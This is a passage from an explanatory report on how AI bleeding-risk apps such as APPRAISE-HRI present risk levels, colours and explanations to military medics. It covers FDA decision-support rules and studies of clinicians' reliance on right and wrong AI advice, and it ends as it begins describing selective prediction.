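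Those students could not inspect a container themselves, but the medic can examine her casualty. An earlier experiment with the same simulation let some participants open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Those with the three-stage display checked 92% of the middle-level alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and acted on the other red alerts immediately. They made no fewer errors than people who had a yes-or-no alarm and the same chance to check, but they got more of their other work done. If that holds for medics, levels may help mainly by showing which casualties need a second look, leaving more attention for the others.

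### How APPRAISE-HRI sorts casualties

The Army's app for bleeding alerts, APPRAISE-HRI, sorts casualties into three risk levels. *Automated analysis of vital signs to identify patients with substantial bleeding* reports that an earlier version flagged haemorrhage a median of 20 minutes before the patient reached the trauma centre, and argues that this could free medics to watch the patient instead of the monitor.

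It uses three vital signs: heart rate, systolic blood pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) and diastolic blood pressure (the low point between beats). A ZOLL Propaq M monitor sends them to an Android phone by Bluetooth. The software then works in three steps:

1. It discards unreliable readings and checks that enough recent ones remain. Lagasse describes how the developers learned to filter out values beyond the possible range and jumps in heart rate that came from the shaking of an air ambulance.
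2. It enters the heart rate and the pulse pressure, which is the gap between the two blood pressures, into a linear regression. This multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to give a score from 0 to 1.
3. It cuts that score into Level I (low), Level II (average) or Level III (high).

The phone shows the level beside the vital signs and updates it every minute. It does not show the score from the second step.

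*APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) describes a model built on 540 hours of recordings from 1,659 trauma patients, after 1,029 of the original 2,688 were excluded for poor data and other reasons. It counted patients as bleeding if they had a documented bleeding injury and received at least one unit of red cells within 24 hours of admission, which 198 patients did. When it compared a patient's risk levels over time, the level stayed the same in more than 70% of comparisons. A medic who sees the level change from II to III can't tell from the screen whether the patient is deteriorating or the readings are noisy.

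The FDA cleared the app in April 2024. Its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *APPRAISE-HRI* (2024), describes a usability test with Army medics. The medics interpreted the output correctly, found it easy to determine a patient's bleeding risk with the app, and agreed that it would help them identify patients at risk. This is evidence that medics can read three risk levels, but it doesn't show that they read levels better than percentages, or that they choose better among casualties with the app than without it.

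The main evidence for clearance was a test of the algorithm alone. The Army ran the finished software on recorded vital signs from 5,895 adult trauma patients, collected during transport to hospital at eight sites and in an emergency department at a ninth. Trauma registries showed that 543 of them had a haemorrhage. An independent statistician at Boston University analysed the results blind, according to U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025).

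### What a level means

The study's main results were likelihood ratios, which show how many times more common a result is in patients with a condition than in patients without it. The first reading was Level III for 261 of the 543 bleeding patients (48.1%) and 374 of the 5,352 others (7.0%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 6.88, so bleeding patients were nearly seven times as likely as the others to get that reading.

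A likelihood ratio does not give a patient's risk. To find that, one also needs the prevalence, which is the share of all casualties who are bleeding. The calculation uses odds, the number of people with the condition for each person without it:

odds of bleeding after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

In the study, 9.2% of patients were bleeding, which is odds of about 0.10. Multiplying those odds by 6.88 gives 0.70, which is a risk of 0.70 / 1.70, or 41%. If the app were used after an explosion that left 30% of casualties bleeding, the odds would be 0.43 before the reading and 2.95 after it, which is a risk of 75%.

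| Level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Risk at 9.2% prevalence | Risk at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) | 2% | 7% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | 7% | 23% |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 6.88 (6.04–7.84) | 41% | 75% |

The same label therefore means very different risks. Most of the patients given Level III in the study (374 of 635) were not bleeding, and Level I does not rule out bleeding. At 30% prevalence, a casualty labelled "low" has a 7% risk, the same as one labelled "average" in the study.

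These differences can change what the medic should do. If she should evacuate anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, only Level III qualifies in the study's population, but Level II also qualifies at 30% prevalence. A training card that reads "Level III: evacuate; Level II: wait" would suit the study's population, but at 30% prevalence it would leave behind a group in which nearly one in four men is bleeding.

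The phone cannot determine the prevalence of bleeding, and the medic may change it by choosing whom to monitor. If she has one monitor for four casualties and attaches it to a man who looks pale, he comes from a group with a higher rate of bleeding than trauma patients in general. But if she chose him because of his fast pulse, using that higher rate would count his heart rate twice.

The 30% example assumes that the ratios stay the same, but they may not. The FDA's summary reports consistent performance across age groups, study sites and types of injury, except in identifying bleeding among patients with penetrating wounds. It attributes this mainly to the small number of such patients in the data. Gunshots and shell fragments cause penetrating wounds, so it is a serious question whether the civilian figures apply to combat.

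The name "average" is also slightly misleading. The FDA's summary describes Level II as a likelihood of bleeding equivalent to that of a trauma population, which would mean a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.00 in the development study but 0.70 in the larger validation, where the interval excluded 1. Level II patients bled less often than average there because so many of the bleeding patients had been classified as Level III.

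### Two other military displays

The Compensatory Reserve Index (CRI) uses the shape of the pulse wave at a fingertip to estimate the body's remaining capacity to compensate for lost blood. The body compensates by narrowing blood vessels and speeding up the heart, so blood pressure can look normal until shortly before collapse. Joint Base San Antonio compares the display to a car's fuel gauge and suggests that it will help medics with little battlefield experience. Uniformed Services University's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* (2026) describes a newer version, in which a neural network extracts 57 features from each 20 seconds of the wave and gives a score from 100% (full capacity) to 0%.

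Researchers usually divide the scale into three colours. *Validating clinical threshold values for a dashboard view* reports measurements from 285 trauma patients on arrival at an emergency department. The best cut-offs for predicting haemorrhage were red below 30%, yellow from 30% to 59%, and green from 60% up. Only 32 of the patients were bleeding, and the researchers chose the cut-offs to fit the same 285 patients, so the boundaries need testing on others. A reading close to a boundary may also get the wrong colour, because the median absolute error was 19% in the volunteers with simulated blood loss.

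The FDA did not endorse any cut-offs when it authorised the original device. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN160020)* reports a simulation in which users interpreted the value correctly, and explains that this test was enough partly because the device had no alarms and came with no claims about thresholds. According to Innolitics, the device is for adults aged 19 to 36 without cardiovascular disease who are lying still on their backs. A casualty in the back of a truck meets few of those conditions, and Innolitics also reports that the device's makers had not studied it in trauma patients.

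Red on this gauge means a man is close to collapse, while the highest level in APPRAISE-HRI means he resembles patients who turned out to be bleeding. A badly dehydrated soldier could have a low reserve without any bleeding, and a man who has just begun to bleed could still have most of his reserve. Medics who carry both tools would have to learn two meanings for the top warning.

A third tool, 4TDS, shows both risk levels and probabilities on the same phone. *Real Time Battlefield Casualty Care Decision Support* (Nemeth, Amos-Binks and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that receives vital signs from a sensor on the casualty. One screen shows low, medium or high risk of haemorrhage, using the APPRAISE algorithm, along with the probability that the casualty will need a massive transfusion. Another shows the probability of shock up to 90 minutes ahead. In tests on intensive-care data,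 the shock model scored 0.83 at onset and 0.78 at 90 minutes ahead, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

Seventeen experienced military medical staff helped shape the design by reviewing rough versions of the screens. They said that 30 minutes' warning of shock would be more than enough. In a later trial, 47 medics assessed two simulated casualties and rated the displays from 1 to 7. They gave the haemorrhage levels 6.1 for usefulness and the transfusion probability 5.8, and their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.6 with each. The two displays covered different things, so the ratings are not a fair comparison of formats, but the medics showed no strong dislike of a probability. Nemeth and colleagues report that every participant assessed the casualties accurately, but no group worked from the vital signs alone, so it is unclear how much the displays contributed.

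### Colour in the field

Colour makes a risk level quick to find on a screen, but colours already have meanings in medicine. On a triage tag, red means that a casualty needs immediate treatment, yellow that treatment can wait, green that the injuries are minor, and black that the casualty is dead or beyond help. Patient monitors follow a similar scheme. The conventional monitor in *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information* shows a yellow message when a vital sign is slightly outside its limits and a red one when the deviation is serious.

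A medic will therefore read red as urgency. If designers used colour for the algorithm's confidence instead, with green for high and red for low, a man identified with high confidence as bleeding would appear in green. The medic might leave him and hurry to a red casualty whose assessment was very uncertain. Designers who want to show doubt need another cue, such as a dashed outline, a question mark or the words "check readings".

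Colouring the bleeding risk itself matches the tags better, but not perfectly. A choking man needs a red tag even if the app puts him at low risk of bleeding, and a man at high risk may have injuries no one can survive. A medic who copied the phone's colour onto the tag would get both wrong. Labelling the colour "bleeding risk" on the screen makes that mistake less likely.

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, supports the use of red for urgency by assigning flashing red to high-priority alarms and flashing yellow to medium-priority ones. The U.S. Defense Department's design standard for human engineering, MIL-STD-1472, likewise associates red with failure or danger, yellow with caution and green with normal operation. The FDA's rule for software of this type requires developers to show that they have dealt with the risk of users misreading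 the indicator, and to supply guidance on interpretation and a list of factors that may affect the output, but it doesn't prescribe colours. The two standards that the APPRAISE-HRI summary cites, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, cover risk management and software development rather than screen design.

Some users cannot rely on colour. About one man in twelve of European descent has a colour-vision deficiency, usually difficulty telling red from green. Armed forces test recruits for it, but if the medic becomes a casualty, whoever uses her phone instead may have no test on record.

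At night, everyone has trouble telling the colours apart. Under a red lamp, a red tag and a white tag look alike and a green one looks almost black. A red filter over a phone screen turns every colour into a shade of red. Most night-vision goggles show the scene in a single colour, and an ordinary phone screen can be too bright for them or give away the medic's position. MIL-STD-3009 sets requirements for lighting that works with such goggles, but it covers aircraft, and there may be no equivalent standard for a medic on the ground with a commercial phone.

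The remedy is to make every level readable without colour. APPRAISE-HRI labels each level with a word and a Roman numeral, but I, II and III are easy to confuse on a small, shaking screen. One, two or three bars in fixed positions would be easier to tell apart, and a different vibration for each level would let the medic keep the screen dark. Shape can also add information. One blood-pressure monitor for maternity care pairs its traffic lights with an arrow that points up for high blood pressure and down for shock, so two red lights with opposite meanings look different.

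### What to do with the middle level

The usual complaint about three risk levels is that low and high suggest an action, but "average" doesn't help the medic decide what to do. At least one physician who worked with such a display found "medium risk" unhelpful.

In the validation data, 3,888 of the 5,895 patients, or about two in three, got Level II. The medic should therefore expect two or three of her four casualties to be rated average. Level II contained 257 of the 543 bleeding patients, almost as many as Level III. If she acts only on Level III, she will find 48% of the bleeding casualties. If she acts on Levels II and III, she will find 95% of them but will have selected 77% of all casualties, which is little help when there is one vehicle.

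This is partly a consequence of the strong results at either end. Developers can make Level III more reliable by raising its lower boundary and Level I more reliable by lowering its upper one, but both changes move more patients into the middle. The high likelihood ratio of 6.88 applies to only 11% of the patients in the study.

Defenders reply that each level should come with a protocol, and that the middle level can have its own instruction. A protocol for APPRAISE-HRI might require the medic to examine Level III casualties first and request evacuation for them unless she finds another explanation. For Level II, she might have to check the chest, abdomen and pelvis, look under the body armour and read the screen again in five minutes. For Level I, she might have to treat others first but return if anything changes. "Average" would then be an instruction to look for more evidence, as participants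 did after middle alerts when they could check the containers.

4TDS already partly does this, because its haemorrhage level can start the calculation of whether the casualty will need a massive transfusion. In *Nurses' Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*, a survey in Malawian critical-care units, nurses gave an average of 4.38 out of 5 to the statement that they prioritise by alarm level when several alarms sound at once, but nobody observed whether they did. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors in hospitals, argues that researchers should measure the response to an alert as an outcome in its own right, including whether anyone went to the bedside and what they did there. For APPRAISE-HRI, that would mean counting how many Level II casualties medics re-examined and how many bleeds they found by doing so.

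The medical service would have to write such a protocol, because the FDA cleared the app to inform clinical management, not to direct treatment. This is useful because a medical officer can write one set of actions for a training accident, where few casualties are bleeding, and another for an artillery strike, where Level II alone may justify a seat on the evacuation vehicle. Jaques Reifman, who led the app's development, told the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command that clear levels are most valuable when evacuation is delayed and medics must hold casualties for long periods with few resources. Delay also gives the medic time to repeat the readings and re-examine casualties at the middle level, if she has enough help and monitors.

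## The case for showing reasons, and how explanations have fared

A medic who sees "Level III" on her phone can't tell what produced it. A casualty may have a racing heart and a narrow pulse pressure because he is bleeding into his abdomen, or his blood-pressure cuff may have slipped when someone dragged him behind a wall, giving a false reading. The screen would look the same in both cases, and a percentage wouldn't help her tell them apart. Advocates of showing reasons argue that a line such as "high, mainly because of blood pressure 84/66" would prompt her to check the cuff, tighten it if needed and take the reading again.

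The argument for showing reasons is strong because a medic beside the casualty can check whether the blood pressure cuff is on properly, and the software can't. APPRAISE-HRI discards impossible values, but a wrong reading that looks plausible can get through.

Showing a model's reasons can also expose its faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model, built by Deasy and colleagues, that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of variables that nobody had selected beforehand. Closer examination showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. Such a model may do well in the hospital that supplied its data but fail where religious visits follow a different pattern. Accuracy figures from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, but a nurse who saw "priest's visit" on a list of inputs would spot it at once. However, finding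 this fault took an unhurried examination of the whole model, which is a different task from reading the explanation for one casualty at the roadside.

Some writers argue that software should explain its output because clinicians won't trust it otherwise. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* makes this argument for life-or-death conditions such as shock. But more trust is only useful if the output deserves it, so the case for showing reasons depends on whether they help people catch errors.

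### Kinds of explanation

Feature contributions divide a risk score among the measurements behind it. Suppose a model gives the average casualty a 20% risk of bleeding. Entering this man's fast heart rate alone raises the score to 30%, entering his narrow pulse pressure alone raises it to 25%, and entering both raises it to 55%, because the model adds extra risk for the combination. The heart rate therefore adds 10 points if it is entered first and 30 if it is entered second, an average of 20. The pulse pressure adds 5 or 25, an average of 15. The phone can show "heart rate +20, pulse pressure +15", which accounts for the whole 35-point difference between this man and the average casualty. These averages over every possible order are called Shapley values. They describe how the model calculated the score, so a large contribution from heart rate doesn't mean that blood loss made his heart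 race.

For images, software can highlight the region that most affected the output. A medic might hold a portable ultrasound probe to a casualty's side to look for a dark stripe of fluid between the liver and the kidney, which after an injury is probably blood. To make a heat map, the software can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. If the brightest part of the map is over the stripe, the output is at least based on the right part of the image. If it is over the shadow of a rib, she should scan again. The map shows which region affected the output, but she still has to guess what the model treated that region as.

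A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "Level II if pulse pressure were 30 instead of 18". It suggests which reading to repeat and how wrong that reading would have to be to change the output. It is not treatment advice, because a drug that raised the man's blood pressure might change the level on the screen without stopping his bleeding.

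Another approach is to show similar past cases: "Of the 20 recorded patients with the closest readings, 11 were bleeding." This gives the medic a natural frequency and lets her consider whether her casualty resembles those patients. Its weakness is that the matches depend on how the software defines "closest". If it compares only heart rate and blood pressure, it may match a soldier hit by shell fragments with 20 civilians from car crashes.

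A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences, which a language model can now write: "Fast heart rate with a narrow pulse pressure suggests blood loss that his body is still compensating for. No external wound on record, so examine the abdomen and pelvis." A medic needs no training to read this, but reading it takes about seven seconds, and the medic may have only one. The rationale also may not describe how the software reached its output. For example, a regression on two numbers can produce the risk level, and a language model can then write a sensible paragraph that cites considerations the regression never used.

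### The regulator's version of the argument

United States law already treats checkable reasons as a safeguard. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The current guidance on them is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full. In brief, the software must:

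1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or offer recommendations on them;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

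Under the fourth criterion, Congress was willing to let the software go without FDA review only if it showed its reasons, so that the professional could check them.

This idea is harder to apply to urgent decisions, and the FDA has changed its explanation of why. Under its 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains. Software that gave a single specific recommendation also failed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote a passage in which the FDA treated any "risk probability or risk score" for a specific condition the same way. On that reading, an app that displayed a 40% risk of bleeding was a device, no matter how well it explained the figure.

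The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It dropped the passage about risk scores and said it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also moved its discussion of automation bias, and most of its text on time-critical decisions, from the third criterion to the fourth. It left one reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, then deleted it when it reissued the document on 29 January.

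In the reissued text, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that removing these factors from the third criterion widens the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to time-critical software has not changed. Covington's reading fits the text better because software must meet all four criteria, so an urgent tool that now passes the third still fails the fourth.

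The FDA's new reasoning does matter for what a screen should show. The agency used to object to the kind of recommendation that urgent software gives, and now objects that the user has no time to check it. If the agency is right, displayed reasons protect a patient only when someone has time to examine them, and the medic with four casualties often doesn't have that time.

Covington notes that the FDA has left the term "time-critical" undefined since 2022. In the agency's examples, it won't enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that developers can't tell which periods in between would count as time-critical.

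The examples also blur the two criteria that the revision was meant to separate. One concerns software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major centre. The FDA says it fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because its output is specific and time-critical, but doesn't say which property fails which criterion. The FDA would probably treat a trauma app the same way if ambulance crews typed their findings into it. APPRAISE-HRI could not qualify whatever explanation it displayed, because it reads a stream of vital signs. The FDA counts even hourly heart-rate measurements as a pattern, so such software fails the first criterion.

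For developers who want to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends flagging "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values" in the output and putting the most decision-relevant information first to avoid overload. The guidance is not binding, but a warning about a doubtful cuff reading fits the first recommendation and would be as useful on a regulated device as on an exempt one.

The FDA's evidence is also in dispute. The agency writes that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the point controversial, since physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice and the paper predates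 the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's age doesn't make it wrong, but a single aerospace paper is weak support for a rule that covers all of medicine.

Newer clinical research supports part of the FDA's claim. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. When the advice was wrong, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI system, but the label did not affect their diagnostic accuracy, which is another case of stated attitudes not matching behaviour. No group worked without advice, so some of these physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. The study is good evidence that physicians often fail to reject bad advice, but it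 can't show whether urgency makes them worse at rejecting it, because it did not vary time pressure.

### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports an early large test of whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is faulty. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw a standard model's predictions for some cases, and for others the predictions of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

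| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | about 76% | about 77% |
| Biased model | about 62% | about 64% |

Accuracy was 73% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference between those losses could easily be due to chance (95% interval, −2.7 to 7.2 points).

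This result is a problem for supporters of explanations, because the biased model's heat maps contained a clue to the fault. Some of them highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of old age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians who understood the maps and checked them should have caught the fault. The clinicians either didn't check the maps or couldn't tell what the coloured patches meant.

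### Written reasons from a language model

Heat maps are hard to interpret, so plain sentences might have done better. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan, who made 3,855 decisions. For each of 15 short cases, students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning with the advice. The model was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, and the students scored 61.7% on similar questions without help. "Accuracy" here is the share of points on the right drug, so it measures how strongly a student believed in that answer, not what the student would have prescribed.

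When the advice was right, reasons raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Because the advice was right in about 73% of cases, the students came out ahead overall:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

Another version of the paper, the undated *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different figures. It reports a gain of 4.3 points, a loss of 4.6 and a net effect of 3.2, but that gain and loss would produce a net effect of only 1.9. The version with 6.3 and 4.9 is dated December 2025 and cites a web page accessed in late November, so it is probably the later one. Its figures are also consistent with one another, so they are the better ones to use. Both versions show a gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong.

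The experiment also varied how it displayed the model's certainty, as a later breast-cancer study did with confidence scores. Half of the students saw one recommended drug, and the others saw the model's top two choices with a percentage for each, such as 70% and 30%.

| Advice shown | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
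| One drug, with reasons | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Two drugs with percentages and reasons | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Percentages alone made students follow the advice less closely whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit when it was wrong and the harm when it was right roughly cancelled out. Khanna and colleagues stress that, when the AI was wrong, adding reasons did more harm alongside percentages (a loss of 6.6 points) than alongside a single drug (a loss of 3.1). They suggest that a convincing paragraph removes the doubt that "70%" would otherwise raise. But the two losses differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. And when the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages and reasons (11.6%) still did slightly better than students who saw a single drug without reasons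 (10.4%).

The harm fell mainly on students whose first choice was correct. When the AI's choice was wrong, showing its reasons cut these students' accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. When the student was wrong and the AI was right, showing reasons raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. The medic would be in the same position as the first group if she rightly suspected that a man was bleeding, but the phone rated him as low risk and gave a sensible-looking paragraph about his steady pulse.

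### Why reasons raise reliance on wrong outputs too

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, as the likelihood-ratio calculation for APPRAISE-HRI did. Let μ be the AI's accuracy, here 0.73. When the AI is wrong, the model assumes that it is equally likely to name any of the four other drugs, so each gets a quarter of the remaining 0.27. A student who weighed the advice correctly would calculate:

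odds on the recommended drug after the advice = odds before × μ / ((1 − μ) / 4)

The last term is 0.73 / 0.0675, or about 10.8. A student who first gave the drug a 30% chance has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 10.8 raises the odds to 4.6, which is a probability of 82%.

Reasons multiply the odds by another factor, exp(λq), where q is how convincing the reasons seem and λ is how easily this student is swayed. If the factor is 2, the odds double to 9.3 and the student ends up 90% confident. The accuracy of the advice does not justify the extra 8 points.

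The factor is harmful because it is the same for right and wrong advice. A language model generates its reasons from the case and its chosen answer, without access to the truth, so on this account its reasons are equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. People are used to colleagues who hesitate when they are unsure, and they read fluency as a sign of knowledge. Equal persuasiveness is an assumption, however. If a language model's reasons were vaguer or less coherent when its answer was wrong, a careful reader could use that difference to help detect errors.

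The students' answers suggest that the reasons did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues used each change in a student's belief to infer how accurate the student thought the AI was. Without reasons, students treated it as 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. With reasons, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%. So the students had some ability to spot bad advice, but the reasons raised their reliance on good and bad advice by three or four points and left the gap about the same.

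Reasons did worse on a second measure, which was how far students moved their points after the advice, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. Reasons increased the movement by 0.030 when the advice was right and by 0.084 when it was wrong. When wrong advice came with reasons, students also concentrated their points on fewer drugs, so they became surer of wrong answers. A medic who became surer in the same way would have less reason to keep examining the patient, for example by checking under body armour.

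### Laypeople and physicians

If explanations mislead people because they can't judge the reasons, people who know more should be harder to mislead. The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison between 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from images with help from an AI system. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists the displays: a prediction with the model's confidence, or a prediction supported by similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

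Laypeople reacted to written explanations much as the medical students had. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone or the similar images did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with written explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Laypeople often grew more confident whether or not the AI was right.

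Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But the explanations didn't make them better at diagnosis either. Digital Health Insights reports that their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the bare prediction and 17.7% with written explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 153 physicians, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The explanations had one clear benefit. Physicians' confidence matched their correctness more closely, which could help them decide which patients to examine again in work that allows a second look.

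It is uncertain where the medic falls between these groups. Medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Orson Xu, the study's lead author, as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". A medic on a first deployment may have seen few patients with hidden bleeding, which would put her closer to the students.

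Knowledge doesn't fully protect people from being misled, though. Among the students in Wuhan, those who scored well on a first test but were unsure of their answers lost the most from seeing reasons when the AI was wrong (12.4 points). Khanna and colleagues call them "humble experts", though they were all students, and the analysis was exploratory. The two results are compatible if clinicians are protected by their willingness to stand by their own assessment, which experience tends to strengthen but a good test score doesn't guarantee.

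Physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, and Columbia DBMI reports that this was particularly strong when written explanations came first. An app could therefore ask the medic for her own assessment before it shows the level and the reasons. This would add a step for each casualty, which would be hard to justify when she is the only one there to treat them.

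### Reasons that a clinician can check

Defenders of explanations can reply that a fluent paragraph about drugs is a poor test of their case, because the students had no patient to examine. They could check the reasons only against the written case and what they remembered of pharmacology. The argument about the loose cuff concerns reasons that cite a fact the medic can confirm or refute. If the explanation cites a blood pressure of 84/66, she can measure it again, and the new reading won't depend on how well the explanation was written.

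The best evidence for this reply comes from software that diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for the features dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names each feature it finds and outlines it on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether it is there. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with its reasons as well. The title refers to gains in trust and confidence, which are attitudes and not measures of accuracy.

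*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up, measured the decisions of 76 dermatologists. They were more accurate when they saw the AI's reasons along with its predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. If the reasons had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 77 such studies (P = 0.013). The gain did not depend on experience. The same dermatologists worked both with and without the reasons, so practice may account for part of the gain. The overall gain also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors, since the students in Wuhan became more accurate overall but did worse when the AI was wrong.

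The JAMA trial counts against the reply, because its clinicians also had something they could check, a patch of colour that lay on bone instead of lung. The melanoma system may have done better because it named what it had found, so dermatologists knew what to look for inside the outline. If so, "pulse pressure 18" would be a more useful explanation than a coloured patch on an ultrasound image. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

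Researchers can test more directly whether clinicians check reasons by giving them false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for software that recommends insulin doses. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the feature contributions, without warning the physicians, so that the displayed reasons made no medical sense. Physicians who check the reasons should benefit less from these than from the real explanations. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but researchers could run a similar test on a bleeding app in a field exercise. They could loosen the cuff on some of the simulated casualties and count how many medics notice, with and without the reasons on the screen.

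Even perfect checking would miss errors in which the reasons shown are accurate but the prediction is wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns developers that the main contributors to right and wrong predictions may overlap. For example, a frightened, dehydrated soldier can have a heart rate of 130 and a narrow pulse pressure without losing any blood. The phone would list the same two reasons for him as for a man with a ruptured spleen. The medic would check the cuff, find it tight and get the same reading, which wouldn't show her that the rating was wrong. She might even trust the rating more because her check had found no problem.

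These reasons can therefore help her catch a false reading, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate readings. For that, she needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as the feel of his abdomen or an account of what hit him. A list of the inputs can still help a little. If the phone displays "based on heart rate and blood pressure only", she knows that what she feels in his abdomen is new evidence. Another option, which researchers have tried in trauma care, is a display that organises all the findings, including hers, and recommends nothing.

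Khanna and colleagues instead propose showing reasons only when the AI is likely to be right. They estimate that giving reasons to everyone achieves 52% of the benefit of an ideal policy, which would explain only correct advice. Giving them only when the AI's confidence is above its 85th percentile would achieve 70%. These figures are calculated from the students' results, and nobody has tried the policy on clinicians. It would work only if the AI's confidence were reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Even then, hiding only the reasons would be odd, since a medic may still act on a doubtful rating shown without them.

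## The case for withholding doubtful outputs, and how clinicians respond

Khanna and colleagues would hide the reasons for a doubtful output. A more radical proposal is to hide the output too. A medic can't follow a wrong rating that she never sees, even if she is exhausted, new to the job or able to look at the phone for only a second. A percentage, a yellow bar or a list of reasons protects her only if she notices it, understands it and acts on it, and many clinicians with far more time failed to do so in the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues and in the 2023 JAMA trial.

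In a design called selective prediction, the algorithm gives an output only for cases it is likely to get right. For the others, the screen shows that it has abstained.

### How an algorithm abstains

Selective prediction has four steps:

1. The software gives each output a reliability score. The simplest is a confidence score.
2. Developers choose a cut-off, and the software hides every output that scores below it.
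3. They measure coverage, which here means the share of cases that still get an answer.
4. They measure the error rate among the answered cases.

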